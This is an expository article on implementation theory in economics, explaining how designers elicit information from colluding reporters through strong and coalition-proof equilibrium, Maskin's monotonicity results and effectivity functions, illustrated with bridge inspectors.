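# Strong and coalition-proof implementation when reporters can collude

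## How a designer learns from reporters, and what changes when they lie together

Implementation theory, a branch of game theory and economics, studies how a decision maker who does not know the relevant facts can reach the right decision through people who know them but have their own interests. The decision maker, called the designer, sets rules in advance for what each informed person may say and which decision follows from each combination of statements. Each person then says whatever serves their interests best. Leonid Hurwicz laid the foundations in papers of 1960 and 1972, and Eric Maskin found the central theorem in 1977. That theorem assumes that each informed person decides alone what to say. Some rules that work under this assumption fail when a few people can agree on what to say.

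### Three inspectors and a bridge

Three inspectors have examined a bridge and know whether it is safe, but the road authority does not. Each inspector reports "safe" or "unsafe", and the authority adopts the majority verdict. An inspector whose report differs from the other two pays a fine of 2. Each inspector also gains 1 whenever the verdict is "safe", whatever the condition of the bridge, perhaps because they would all lose a contract if the bridge closed. Suppose the bridge is unsafe.

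| Reports | Verdict | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| three "unsafe" | unsafe | 0 each |
| one "safe", two "unsafe" | unsafe | −2 for the liar, 0 for the others |
| two "safe", one "unsafe" | safe | 1 for each liar, −1 for the honest inspector |
| three "safe" | safe | 1 each |

If the other two report honestly, an inspector who lies cannot change the verdict and, because of the fine, gets −2 instead of 0. Honest reporting is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of messages from which nobody gains by deviating alone. It would still be an equilibrium without the fine, but an inspector would then be indifferent between lying alone and telling the truth.

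If two inspectors agree to report "safe" in the unsafe state, they form the majority, the verdict changes to "safe", and each one's payoff rises from 0 to 1. The third inspector, who told the truth, gets 1 from the verdict but pays a fine of 2, so she ends at −1. The fine meant to deter lying now gives her a reason to lie too. Once all three report "safe", none of them gains by changing her report, because a lone truth-teller's payoff would fall from 1 to −1. Unanimous lying is therefore a second Nash equilibrium in the unsafe state, and the inspectors prefer it to the first.

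### The designer's problem in general terms

The inspectors are *reporters*, agents who know something the designer does not and send the designer messages. The *state* consists of the facts that determine the reporters' preferences and the outcomes the designer wants. In the bridge example, the state is either safe or unsafe. A *mechanism* specifies the messages each reporter can send and the outcome of every combination of messages. Outcomes may include payments, such as the fine. A *social choice rule* lists the outcomes the designer wants in each state. The notation below follows the survey *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002). Reporter $i$ sends the message $m_i$, the combination of messages $m$ produces the outcome $h(m)$, the social choice rule prescribes the set of outcomes $F(\theta)$ in state $\theta$, and $u_i(a,\theta)$ is reporter $i$'s payoff from outcome $a$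 in that state.

*Full implementation* means that in every state the equilibrium outcomes of the mechanism are exactly those the rule prescribes. *Partial implementation* requires only that some equilibrium lead to a prescribed outcome. The vote with fines achieves partial but not full implementation in Nash equilibrium, because a unanimous "safe" vote is also an equilibrium when the bridge is unsafe.

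This gap can remain even when honesty is each reporter's best message whatever the others send. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, gives median schemes as an example. If three people each name a room temperature and the thermostat takes the middle one, no one can do better than to name the temperature he likes. But if all three name 30 degrees, none of them can change the result alone, so 30 degrees is an equilibrium, though they may all hate it. A designer who settles for partial implementation has to hope that the reporters reach the right equilibrium. This is least likely when they can talk to each other, because they will steer towards the one that suits them.

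A second distinction is how much the reporters know. Under *complete information*, the state is common knowledge among the reporters but unknown to the designer, as in the inspectors' case. Reporters have *private information* when each knows some of the facts and assigns probabilities to the rest, for example if each inspector had examined a different pier. The equilibrium concept used for private information is Bayesian equilibrium, in which each reporter maximises his expected payoff given those probabilities. Maskin's theorem is about complete information, which is the simpler case.

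### Strong equilibrium

A combination of messages is a Nash equilibrium if no reporter can gain by changing only their own message. Robert Aumann introduced a condition that also covers groups in 1959, in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games*. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann 1960) defines a strong equilibrium point as one where no coalition can raise the payoff of all its members by changing their strategies while everyone else keeps theirs. Aumann wanted the concept for games that the same players repeat forever, where it expressed the idea of a steady state.

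For a mechanism, the combination $m$ is a *strong equilibrium* in state $\theta$ if there is no group $C$ of reporters, of any size, with alternative messages $m'_C$ such that

$$u_i\big(h(m'_C, m_{-C}),\theta\big) > u_i\big(h(m),\theta\big)\quad\text{for every } i \in C,$$

where $m_{-C}$ stands for the unchanged messages of the reporters outside the group. Groups of one count, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. The group of all reporters counts too, so no other outcome that the mechanism can produce is strictly better for everyone. The inequality is strict for each member: a plan that leaves one participant exactly where he was does not upset a strong equilibrium.

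By this standard, the inspectors' vote has the same single equilibrium in both states, in which all three report "safe". Each of them then gets the highest possible payoff, so no group can improve. Unanimous "unsafe" fails because any two inspectors can raise their payoffs from 0 to 1 by switching to "safe". When the bridge is safe, joint deviation helps the authority, because it rules out unanimous "unsafe", which is a Nash equilibrium in that state too.

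Maskin (1978), in *Implementation and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, gives a two-person example of the same benefit. Two people choose between $a$ and $b$. The designer wants $b$ if both prefer it and $a$ otherwise, and the mechanism selects $b$ only if both ask for it. If both prefer $b$ but ask for $a$, neither can change the result alone, so their reports form a Nash equilibrium with the wrong outcome. It is not a strong equilibrium, because both gain by switching to $b$ together. The mechanism therefore fully implements the rule in strong equilibrium but not in Nash equilibrium. Coalitions can remove good equilibria as well as bad ones, so whether they help the designer depends on the rule and the mechanism.

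Here, "strong implementation" always means full implementation in strong equilibrium, where groups can deviate together. Other authors use it for full implementation in whatever equilibrium concept they choose, without considering coalitions. In *Complexity of Strong Implementability*, Thielen and Krumke (2009) call a social choice function strongly implemented when the mechanism has an equilibrium and every equilibrium yields the right outcome, and weakly implemented when some equilibrium does. They use Bayesian equilibrium, which considers only individual deviations, so a theorem about strong implementation in their sense does not guarantee the right outcome when reporters collude.

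### Which rules survive individual deviations

Maskin's condition for Nash implementation uses the *lower contour set* $L_i(a,\theta)$, the outcomes that reporter $i$ ranks no higher than $a$ in state $\theta$. The condition, *Maskin monotonicity*, requires that if $a \in F(\theta)$ and $L_i(a,\theta) \subseteq L_i(a,\theta')$ for every reporter $i$, then $a \in F(\theta')$. In words, if the designer wants $a$ in one state, and no reporter ranks $a$ lower in a second state, the designer must want $a$ there too.

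This condition is necessary for full implementation in Nash equilibrium. If an equilibrium yields $a$ in the first state, every outcome a reporter could reach by changing only his own message lies in his lower contour set at $a$, because otherwise he would change it. If all those sets stay the same or grow in the second state, the same messages are still an equilibrium there and still yield $a$. Full implementation requires every equilibrium outcome to be prescribed, so $a$ must be prescribed in the second state too.

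Maskin (2007) illustrates the point in his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, with an energy authority and two consumers. In the first state, Alice ranks gas, oil, coal, nuclear from best to worst. In the second, coal and nuclear swap places in her ranking. Bob ranks nuclear, oil, coal, gas in both states. An authority that wants oil in the first state and nuclear in the second cannot guarantee both. Oil does not fall in either consumer's ranking, so any equilibrium messages that produce oil in the first state are still an equilibrium in the second.

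The bridge inspectors fail the same test more drastically. Their preferences over verdicts and fines are identical in the two states, so any mechanism has the same equilibria whether the bridge is safe or not. As Maskin and Sjostrom note, a rule that prescribes different outcomes in two states can be implemented only if at least one reporter ranks some pair of outcomes differently in them. Under the vote with fines, honesty is one equilibrium among others, and no scheme of fines could make it the only one unless at least one inspector's preferences depended on whether the bridge is safe.

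The second condition, *no veto power*, requires that an outcome which all reporters but one rank first be among those the rule prescribes. This often holds automatically. When the outcome is a division of goods and everyone wants more for himself, no two people share a first choice, so with three or more reporters every rule satisfies the condition. A voting rule can violate it. Suppose three voters rank four options under the Borda count, which gives 4 points for a first place down to 1 for a last. One voter puts $a$ first and $b$ last, while the other two put $b$ first and $a$ second. Option $a$ wins by 10 points to 9, although two of the three voters rank $b$ first.

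By Maskin's theorem, any social choice rule that satisfies monotonicity and no veto power can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium when there are three or more reporters. The 1977 version lacked a complete proof, which other economists supplied in the 1980s, and Maskin published the theorem in full in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999). Monotonicity is necessary for full implementation but not quite sufficient by itself, while no veto power helps to guarantee it but is not necessary.

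Monotonicity is the harder of the two conditions to satisfy. If reporters may hold any rankings, including ties, a monotonic rule that selects a single outcome in each state must select the same outcome in every state. The theorem is therefore most useful when the designer can rule out some rankings in advance or accept several outcomes in the same state. The rule that accepts every weakly Pareto optimal outcome, meaning every outcome for which there is no alternative that all reporters strictly prefer, satisfies both conditions whatever rankings are possible.

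### How the canonical mechanism works

The proof builds a mechanism that works for every such rule. An extended version of the bridge example shows how it works. The inspectors now have names, one of them is reluctant to lie, and the authority has a third option, so it can open the bridge, restrict it to light traffic or close it. It wants to open the bridge if it is safe and close it if it is unsafe.

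| Inspector | Ranking if unsafe | Ranking if safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (number 1) | close, restrict, open | open, restrict, close |
| Ben (number 2) | open, close, restrict | open, close, restrict |
| Cleo (number 3) | restrict, open, close | restrict, open, close |

Only Ada's ranking depends on the state, but that is enough for monotonicity to hold. Closing falls from her first choice to her last when the state changes from unsafe to safe, and opening does the same when it changes from safe to unsafe. The no-veto-power condition also holds, because Ada and Ben both rank opening first in the safe state, where the authority wants it, and no two inspectors share a first choice in the unsafe state.

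Each inspector announces an outcome, a state and a whole number from 1 to 3. Maskin and Sjostrom give three rules for what happens next. The rules apply to any number $n \geq 3$ of reporters, with the whole number then running from 1 to $n$.

1. Consensus. If all announce the same outcome and the same state, and the outcome is one the designer wants in that state, it takes effect.
2. A single dissenter. If all but one announce the same outcome and state, the dissenter gets the outcome he names only if he would rank it no higher than the others' outcome in the state the others announced. Otherwise the others' outcome takes effect.
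3. An integer game. In every other case the designer adds up the whole numbers and divides by $n$. The remainder picks out a reporter, with remainder 0 standing for reporter $n$, and the outcome that this reporter named takes effect.

Suppose the bridge is unsafe and all three announce "close, unsafe, 1". Ben would rather have it open, but if he alone asks for that, the designer refuses because he ranks opening above closing in the unsafe state. The designer refuses Cleo either of the outcomes she prefers to closing for the same reason. Ada already has her favourite outcome, so no one gains by deviating alone, and honesty is a Nash equilibrium.

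Suppose all three claim "open, safe" about the same unsafe bridge. Ada can break this consensus by asking for closure. If the bridge were safe, closure would be her worst outcome, so she would gain nothing by asking for it. The designer therefore grants the request, and Ada is better off because the bridge is in fact unsafe. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls a reporter in Ada's position a "whistle-blower" and the outcome she requests a "test allocation". Monotonicity ensures that every false consensus on a wrong outcome has such a whistle-blower.

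The integer game rules out the remaining candidate equilibria. When the messages fall short of a consensus, all the reporters, or all but one, could each change their message to trigger the integer game and choose a number that wins it. In equilibrium none of them wants to, so each must already be getting their favourite outcome, and by no veto power the designer wants that outcome too. In the unsafe state no two inspectors share a favourite, so disagreement is never an equilibrium there. Maskin and Sjostrom use such mechanisms to show the limits of what any mechanism can achieve, not as realistic designs, and in an application one would look for something far simpler.

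### Where a group breaks it

Maskin's lecture explains why three reporters are easier to handle than two. If one of two people deviates from the expected message, the designer may be unable to tell which one did. With three, the designer can identify the deviator as the one who disagrees with the other two. The dissenter rule and the fine in the inspectors' vote both rely on this, and both assume that only one person deviates at a time. When two of the three inspectors lied in the vote, the honest inspector looked like the deviator.

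The canonical mechanism resists joint lies better than the vote does. Suppose the bridge is unsafe, but Ben and Cleo, who both prefer it open, jointly announce "open, safe" while Ada still announces "close, unsafe". Ada now counts as the dissenter, so the designer checks her request against her ranking in the safe state. Closure is at the bottom of that ranking, so the designer grants her request, and the bridge stays closed despite the simple joint lie.

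Ben and Cleo can do better by disagreeing on purpose. Ben announces "open, safe, 3" and Cleo announces "open, unsafe, 1", while Ada still says "close, unsafe, 1". No two inspectors name the same outcome and state, so there is neither a consensus nor a single dissenter, and the integer game determines the outcome. The numbers add up to 5, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and that remainder selects Ben's outcome. The bridge opens, and both conspirators gain.

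Adding more honest reporters does not fix this. If ninety-eight of a hundred reporters tell the truth, the other two can still trigger the integer game by both naming some other outcome, and either of them can then win it by picking the right number. Any pair can therefore obtain any outcome it likes. Honest consensus in the canonical mechanism is a strong equilibrium only when no two reporters both prefer the same other outcome to the prescribed one. Changing the mechanism does not help in general either. Maskin's 1978 paper shows that, with at least three outcomes and no limit on the possible rankings, no rule satisfying the no-veto-power condition can be implemented in strong equilibrium.

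But Ben and Cleo's pact is also unstable, because Cleo likes restriction best. If Ben keeps to the pact, she can announce "restrict, unsafe, 2" instead. The numbers then add up to 6, the remainder is 0, and Cleo's outcome takes effect. Ben gets his worst outcome and would have done better to stay honest. A *coalition-proof equilibrium* has to withstand only self-enforcing deviations, which are those from which no subgroup of the deviators would make a further self-enforcing deviation. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) introduced the concept in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* for players who can talk freely but cannot bind themselves. If Ben could instead pay Cleo to keep her word and hold her to it, the two would have a *side contract*, an agreement hidden from the designer that fixes the reports of those who join it and any payments between them.

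## What cannot be implemented when every coalition can deviate

Ben and Cleo's pact to open the unsafe bridge was fragile, because Cleo stood to gain by breaking it. Under strong equilibrium, this fragility doesn't matter, because a plan can upset an equilibrium even if its members would not keep to it. In a 1978 paper, published in 1979, Maskin studied which rules a designer can implement under this standard, and his results are mostly negative. Unless he says otherwise, the reporters may rank the outcomes in any way, including ties, and the rule prescribes at least one outcome in every state.

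### Monotonicity stays necessary

Suppose a mechanism implements the rule $F$ in strong equilibrium. $F$ prescribes $a$ in state $\theta$, and $a$ falls in nobody's ranking when the state changes to $\theta'$. Some combination of messages $m$ is then a strong equilibrium in $\theta$ and produces $a$. If $m$ were not a strong equilibrium in $\theta'$, some group $C$ could switch to other messages and obtain an outcome $b$ with

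$$u_i(b,\theta') > u_i(a,\theta')\quad\text{for every } i \in C.$$

So $b$ lies outside the lower contour set $L_i(a,\theta')$ of every member $i$ of the group. Each of these sets contains $L_i(a,\theta)$, so $b$ lies outside $L_i(a,\theta)$ too, which means that every member already preferred $b$ to $a$ in $\theta$. The group would then have deviated in $\theta$, which contradicts $m$ being a strong equilibrium there. Hence $m$ is still a strong equilibrium in $\theta'$, and full implementation requires $F$ to prescribe $a$ in $\theta'$.

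This is the Nash argument with groups in place of individuals, so a rule that fails the monotonicity test when reporters act alone also fails it when they act together. Several familiar voting rules fail it. Suppose seven reporters choose by plurality, where the outcome with the most first places wins. Three rank $a$ first, two rank $b$ first, and two rank $c$ first, $b$ second and $a$ third, so $a$ wins. If the last two swap $b$ and $c$, $a$ has not fallen in anyone's ranking, but $b$ now wins by four first places to three. Maskin and Sjostrom note that the Borda count also fails when there are three or more outcomes.

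Monotonicity is even more restrictive when the designer wants a single outcome in every state. If reporters can hold any ranking without ties, and such a rule selects each of at least three outcomes in some state, then it must always follow one fixed reporter's preferences. Maskin and Sjostrom derive this for Nash implementation, but their argument uses only the fact that Nash implementation requires monotonicity. Strong implementation requires it too, so the result also holds there. Under these conditions, a rule that responds to more than one reporter's preferences must allow several outcomes in some states.

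### What all the reporters together can undo

Because all the reporters can deviate together, every prescribed outcome must be weakly Pareto optimal within the mechanism's range, the set of outcomes it can produce. If everyone strictly preferred another outcome in the range, they would all switch to the messages that produce it.

A rule can be implemented in Nash equilibrium even if it accepts outcomes that every reporter likes less than some other outcome. For example, a rule that accepts every outcome in every state satisfies monotonicity and no veto power, so a designer with three or more reporters can implement it in Nash equilibrium. No mechanism implements this rule in strong equilibrium if, in some state, everyone strictly prefers one outcome to another.

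The words "within the range" matter because reporters can only agree on outcomes that their messages can produce under the rules. If the road authority closes the bridge whatever the inspectors say, closure is a strong equilibrium outcome in every state, even if all three inspectors would like the bridge open. To exclude such cases, Maskin limits the list to outcomes that the rule prescribes in at least one state.

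The same reasoning limits the use of threats. A designer might want the mechanism to be able to impose a punishment that the rule never prescribes, such as dismissing all three inspectors. If he cannot exclude any rankings, there is a possible state in which all three like dismissal best. Dismissal is then the only possible strong equilibrium outcome, so the mechanism fails to implement the rule in that state. A designer can use such a threat only if he knows beforehand that the reporters will dislike the punishment, which is usually a safe assumption with fines.

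### A cycle in which no outcome is stable

No veto power requires a rule to accept any outcome that all reporters but one rank first. It is the milder of Maskin's two conditions for Nash implementation, but it becomes an obstacle when groups can deviate. Suppose there are three reporters and three outcomes, and some mechanism implements in strong equilibrium a rule that satisfies no veto power. One possible state is the following.

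| Reporter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | $a$, $b$, $c$ |
| 2 | $c$, $a$, $b$ |
| 3 | $b$, $c$, $a$ |

The rule prescribes something in this state, so the mechanism must have a strong equilibrium $m^*$ here. Suppose $m^*$ produces $a$. Reporters 2 and 3 both prefer $c$ to $a$. Since $m^*$ is a strong equilibrium, no pair of messages from them produces $c$ while reporter 1 sends $m^*_1$. Reporter 1 alone can therefore block $c$ by sending $m^*_1$. This ability depends only on the mechanism, so he has it in every state.

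In another possible state, reporters 2 and 3 rank $c$ first and reporter 1 ranks it last. No veto power requires the rule to prescribe $c$, so some strong equilibrium must produce it. But reporter 1 could switch to $m^*_1$, which guarantees him $a$ or $b$, and he prefers either to $c$. So no equilibrium can produce $c$, which contradicts the assumption that the mechanism implements the rule.

The other two cases are similar. If $m^*$ produces $b$, reporters 1 and 2 both prefer $a$, so reporter 3 must be able to block $a$. If it produces $c$, reporters 1 and 3 both prefer $b$, so reporter 2 must be able to block $b$. So whichever outcome the mechanism produces in the cyclic state, one reporter has a veto that the rule forbids.

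For $c$ to be an equilibrium outcome when reporter 1 ranks it last, reporters 2 and 3 must be sending messages that produce $c$ whatever he says. The same is true for any pair and any outcome, so a mechanism that satisfies the no-veto-power condition must let any two reporters impose any outcome on the third. In the cyclic state, for each outcome, two reporters prefer the same alternative and can impose it together. The state can still have Nash equilibria, because Nash equilibrium only considers deviations by one reporter at a time.

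Even a permissive rule can be impossible to implement. The rule that accepts every weakly Pareto optimal outcome accepts any of $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the cyclic state, and it satisfies both monotonicity and weak Pareto optimality. Yet no mechanism implements it in strong equilibrium for three reporters and three outcomes, because every combination of messages in the cyclic state gives some pair a reason to deviate. Monotonicity and weak Pareto optimality are therefore necessary but not sufficient. Maskin and Sjostrom credit Dutta and Sen (1991) with the necessary and sufficient condition.

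Maskin builds the same kind of cycle for larger numbers, with $n$ reporters and at least $n$ outcomes. Each reporter's ranking starts at a different place in the cycle, so for each outcome in the cycle, all but one of the reporters prefer the outcome just before it. Any further outcomes go at the bottom of every ranking in the same order, so weak Pareto optimality excludes them.

### Two outcomes, or many reporters

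With only two outcomes there can be no cycle, and Maskin uses a majority vote to show that the impossibility disappears. Three people, none of them indifferent, each ask for $a$ or $b$, and the outcome with at least two requests takes effect. If two people prefer $b$, they can get it by both asking for it, so no strong equilibrium produces $a$. If all three ask for what they prefer, no group can gain by deviating, since any group large enough to change the result includes someone who prefers the current one. The vote therefore implements majority rule in strong equilibrium, and majority rule satisfies the no-veto-power condition.

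Maskin's impossibility theorem does not hold for all the cases he states, which are three or more outcomes and any number of reporters. His cycle of $k$ outcomes requires all but one of the $n$ reporters to agree with each of its $k$ steps, which makes $k(n-1)$ agreements in total. A single reporter can agree with at most $k-1$ of the steps, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle. So $k(n-1)$ can be no larger than $n(k-1)$, which simplifies to $n \leq k$, and the cycle exists only if there are at least as many outcomes as reporters.

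To cover more reporters, Maskin merges several of them into one and repeats the argument. He infers that the merged group has no veto because it cannot force a particular outcome. But a group that cannot force an outcome may still be able to block one, as a small voting scheme shows.

Five reporters choose among $a$, $b$ and $c$. Each strikes one outcome, and two strikes remove an outcome. Five strikes can remove at most two outcomes, so at least one always survives. If more than one survives, the first in alphabetical order takes effect. This scheme is a form of *voting by veto*, in which each voter holds a number of veto cards and each candidate can withstand a certain number of them, as *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (2017) explains. Suppose the five reporters have the same three rankings as before.

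| Reporters | Ranking | Outcome they strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $a$, $b$, $c$ | $c$ |
| 3 and 4 | $c$, $a$, $b$ | $b$ |
| 5 | $b$, $c$, $a$ | $a$ |

Outcomes $b$ and $c$ each receive two strikes, so $a$ takes effect. Reporters 3, 4 and 5 all prefer $c$ to $a$, but they cannot restore it because reporters 1 and 2 cast the two strikes against it. Only reporter 5 prefers $b$ to $a$, and others cast both strikes against it, so the messages form a strong equilibrium.

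Such an equilibrium exists whatever the rankings. With five reporters and three outcomes, at least two reporters must rank the same outcome last. Let two of them strike it, and set them aside. Of the remaining three reporters, at least two rank the same one of the remaining two outcomes lower, and they strike that one. The last reporter strikes anything, and the outcome left over takes effect. Nobody who struck an outcome prefers it to the result, so no group that wants one of the removed outcomes can withdraw the strikes against it. (If a reporter is indifferent, break the tie in any way.)

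The rule that this scheme implements also satisfies no veto power. Suppose four of the five reporters rank $b$ first. Two of them can strike $a$ and the other two can strike $c$, and none of the four prefers either outcome to $b$. So $b$ is a strong equilibrium outcome, as no veto power requires. *Self-implementation of Social Choice Correspondences in Strong Equilibrium* (Peleg and Peters, 2019) studies mechanisms of this general type, in which each reporter submits only a ranking. If such a mechanism treats all reporters alike and gives none of them a veto, it needs at least $2k-1$ reporters for $k$ outcomes. The minimum is three reporters for two outcomes, as in Maskin's majority vote, and five for three outcomes.

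The remaining impossibility is still serious for a designer with a few reporters and many possible decisions. A panel of three inspectors choosing among ten load limits falls well within its range, unless the authority can rule out some of the inspectors' possible rankings in advance.

### Unanimity or the status quo

A designer may want to give each reporter a veto, for example when the decision could take away something that a reporter already has. A rule is *individually rational* if it never prescribes an outcome that some reporter ranks below a fixed status quo $a_0$. Maskin offers a mechanism that gives each reporter this veto. Everyone names an outcome, and if they all name the same one, it takes effect. Otherwise the status quo stands.

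This mechanism fully implements the rule $F_0$, which accepts every outcome that is weakly Pareto optimal and that nobody ranks below the status quo $a_0$. Suppose $a$ is such an outcome and everyone names it. A smaller group that deviates can only bring about $a_0$, which none of its members prefers to $a$. The whole group can reach every outcome, but none is strictly better than $a$ for all of them. So everyone naming $a$ is a strong equilibrium. Conversely, any reporter can break a consensus and restore $a_0$, so no equilibrium outcome can be worse than $a_0$ for anyone. An equilibrium outcome must also be weakly Pareto optimal, because the whole group can reach every outcome.

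The extended bridge example shows how much depends on the choice of status quo. Ada, like the authority, wants an unsafe bridge closed and a safe one opened. Whether or not the bridge is safe, Ben likes opening it best and Cleo likes restricting it best.

| Status quo | Outcome if unsafe | Outcome if safe |
|---|---|---|
| close | close | open |
| restrict | restrict | restrict |
| open | open | open |

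With closing as the status quo, the authority gets what it wants in both states. When the bridge is unsafe, closing is Ada's favourite outcome and she refuses to leave it, so Ben and Cleo, whose pact defeated the canonical mechanism, cannot change the outcome without her. When the bridge is safe, all three prefer opening to closing, and Ben would reject restriction because it is his last choice. Restriction and opening fail as the status quo because each is always somebody's favourite, so Cleo insists on restriction and Ben on opening.

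This success does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the authority knows that only two combinations of rankings can occur. A change in one person's ranking is also enough to prevent it. If Cleo ranked closing second and opening last, she would veto opening, Ben would still veto restriction, and the safe bridge would stay closed.

The mechanism works only if the inspectors talk to each other. Suppose the bridge is safe and all three ask for closure. No single inspector can open it by changing their message, so these messages are a Nash equilibrium with the wrong outcome. The inspectors can escape it only by switching to "open" together. Maskin's two-person game, which implements its rule in strong but not in Nash equilibrium, is the smallest case of the same mechanism, with $a$ as the status quo. A designer who does not know whether the reporters can coordinate would need a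 mechanism that works under both Nash and strong equilibrium.

### The price of protecting every reporter

Maskin's last theorem shows that $F_0$ is the only individually rational rule that a designer can implement in strong equilibrium when rankings are unrestricted. Maskin and Sjostrom show that, under Nash equilibrium with three or more reporters, a designer can also implement the larger rule that accepts every outcome nobody ranks below the status quo, even if everyone would prefer something else.

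An individually rational rule $F$ prescribes only outcomes that nobody ranks below $a_0$. These outcomes are also weakly Pareto optimal because they arise in strong equilibrium, so they all belong to $F_0$. It remains to show that $F$ includes every outcome in $F_0$. One step in Maskin's argument can fail when some reporters are indifferent between two outcomes, but a small change in the construction repairs it.

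Let $a$ be an outcome in $F_0(\theta)$ other than the status quo $a_0$. In a new state $\theta'$, each reporter keeps the outcomes he strictly preferred to $a$ above it, moves $a_0$ to just below $a$, and puts everything else below $a_0$. Apart from $a$ and $a_0$, an outcome can now be acceptable to everyone only if every reporter ranks it strictly above $a$, and no such outcome exists because $a$ was weakly Pareto optimal in $\theta$. That leaves $a$ and $a_0$. Everyone strictly prefers $a$, and $F$ must prescribe something in $\theta'$, so it prescribes $a$.

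Everyone's lower contour set at $a$ is the same in $\theta$ as in $\theta'$, because the construction reordered outcomes only within that set. By monotonicity, $F$ prescribes $a$ in $\theta too. If $a$ is the status quo, the same construction works once we place below $a$ every outcome that the reporter did not strictly prefer to it. So $F$ and $F_0$ coincide.

Under the theorem, the designer can choose only which outcomes go on the list and which of them is the status quo. For example, the rule that always prescribes the status quo is individually rational, and a mechanism with only one possible outcome implements it. This is $F_0$ applied to a list with a single outcome, rather than a second rule.

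Once those choices are made, the reporters decide the rest, and any one of them can stop a change. Adding reporters makes unanimous support for a change less likely. Suppose each reporter independently has a 90 per cent chance of preferring a proposed change to the status quo. The probability that all of them prefer it is about 73 per cent with three reporters, 35 per cent with ten, and half a per cent with fifty.

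The designer also cannot choose among the changes that everyone would accept. If closing is the status quo and all three inspectors rank it last but disagree about whether opening or restricting is best, then opening and restricting are both strong equilibrium outcomes. By Maskin's theorem, if rankings are unrestricted and all three outcomes are on the list, no mechanism that guarantees every inspector the status quo can implement in strong equilibrium a rule that prescribes only "open" in that state.

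## Which rules can be implemented in strong equilibrium, and by what mechanism

The unanimity mechanism gives every reporter a veto, but the five-reporter voting scheme requires two strikes to remove an outcome, so no single reporter can veto it. Both mechanisms work under strong equilibrium, but they implement very different rules because they differ in what each group of reporters can force.

### What each group can force

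Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg made this idea precise in 1982, in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*. The *effectivity function* of a mechanism lists, for each group $T$ of reporters and each set $B$ of outcomes, whether $T$ can force the outcome to lie in $B$. It can if its members have messages $m_T$ such that

$$h(m_T, m_{-T}) \in B\quad\text{for every } m_{-T}.$$

In the voting scheme, where five reporters each strike one of three outcomes, only the size of the group matters.

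| Size of group | What it can force |
|---|---|
| 1 | nothing |
| 2 or 3 | the removal of any one outcome |
| 4 or 5 | any one outcome |

An outcome $x$ is in the *core* in a given state if no group can force a set $B$ such that everyone in the group strictly prefers every outcome in $B$ to $x$. Strong equilibrium outcomes always lie in the core, because a group that could force such a set would deviate. In the earlier example where the scheme produced $a$, four reporters prefer $a$ to $b$ and can force $a$, so $b$ is not in the core. Neither is $c$, because reporters 1 and 2 like it least and can remove it. Three reporters prefer $c$ to $a$, one too few to force $c$, and only one ranks $a$ last, which is too few to remove $a$. So $a$ is the only outcome in the core.

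In Maskin's cyclic state, the core is empty if any two of the three reporters can force any outcome. Moulin and Peleg study effectivity functions whose core is nonempty for all rankings. Their main example is the additive kind, in which the reporters' weights sum to 1, as do the outcomes' weights. A group can force the outcome into a set $B$ if its weight plus the weight of $B$ exceeds 1. The voting scheme is additive, with a weight of 1/5 for each reporter and 1/3 for each outcome. Two reporters can force the outcome into a set of two because 2/5 + 2/3 exceeds 1, but three reporters cannot force a single outcome because 3/5 + 1/3 is less than 1.

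If reporters may hold any rankings and a mechanism has a strong equilibrium in every state, then for any group $T$ that does not include everyone and any set of outcomes $B$, either $T$ can force the outcome into $B$ or the other reporters can keep it out. Because any rankings are possible, there is a state in which $T$'s members prefer every outcome in $B$ to every outcome outside it, while the others prefer the reverse. If the strong equilibrium outcome in that state lies in $B$, the others cannot move it out, so $T$'s messages force it into $B$. If it lies outside $B$, $T$ cannot move it in, so the others' messages keep it out. A designer who takes away one reporter's veto over an outcome must therefore let the others together force that outcome.

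Savva (2020), in *Essays on institutions and implementation*, credits Moulin and Peleg with finding a class of strongly implementable rules that satisfy no veto power, contrary to Maskin's 1978 claim. For a given effectivity function, the core is the largest rule a designer can implement, and under certain conditions the nucleus is the smallest. *Sub-core solutions of the problem of strong implementation* recommends the nucleus where it is available. In *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (2026), voters can first agree to share the gains from a decision, and strong equilibrium again coincides with a form of core stability.

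### An exact test that is hard to apply

Effectivity functions give conditions that an implementable rule must meet, but the conditions known when *Sub-core solutions* appeared are sufficient only when there are at most three outcomes. Dutta and Sen's *Implementation under strong equilibrium* (1991) gave a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, adapting an approach from Nash implementation instead of using effectivity functions. Their Condition γ is complicated, but an equivalent test can be derived from the outcomes that groups can reach when the other reporters keep to their equilibrium messages.

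Call a pair $(a,\theta)$ with $a \in F(\theta)$ a *claim*. If a mechanism implements $F$, every claim has a strong equilibrium that produces $a$ in state $\theta$. Suppose each reporter outside a group $C$ plays his equilibrium strategy for some claim, and let $p$ list the claims they choose, which may differ. Let $X_C(p)$ be the set of outcomes that $C$ can then reach. $F$ is implementable in strong equilibrium exactly when there are sets $X_C(p)$ that meet three requirements.

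1. No set is empty, and a group that takes in new members can still reach everything it could reach before.
2. If everyone outside $C$ makes the same claim $(a,\theta)$, then $X_C(p) \subseteq \bigcup_{i \in C} L_i(a,\theta)$. When $C$ is the group of all reporters, this must hold for every claim. When $C$ is empty, the only outcome is $a$.
3. Suppose $b \in X_C(p)$ and, in state $\theta'$, no group $D$ has an outcome in $X_{C \cup D}(p)$ that all its members strictly prefer to $b$. Then $b \in F(\theta')$.

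The second requirement holds because otherwise the group would have deviated from the equilibrium for $(a,\theta)$. The third holds because the messages that produce $b$ would be a strong equilibrium in $\theta'$, and full implementation then requires the rule to prescribe $b$. Conversely, given such sets, the designer can build a mechanism in which reporters make claims, and those who want something else say so and compete to choose from $X_C(p)$.

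The designer has to find the sets himself, which is difficult because each combination of the reporters' claims needs its own set. Three reporters with strict rankings of three outcomes can be in $6^3 = 216$ states, so each reporter has at least 216 possible claims, and the three can combine their claims in at least ten million ways.

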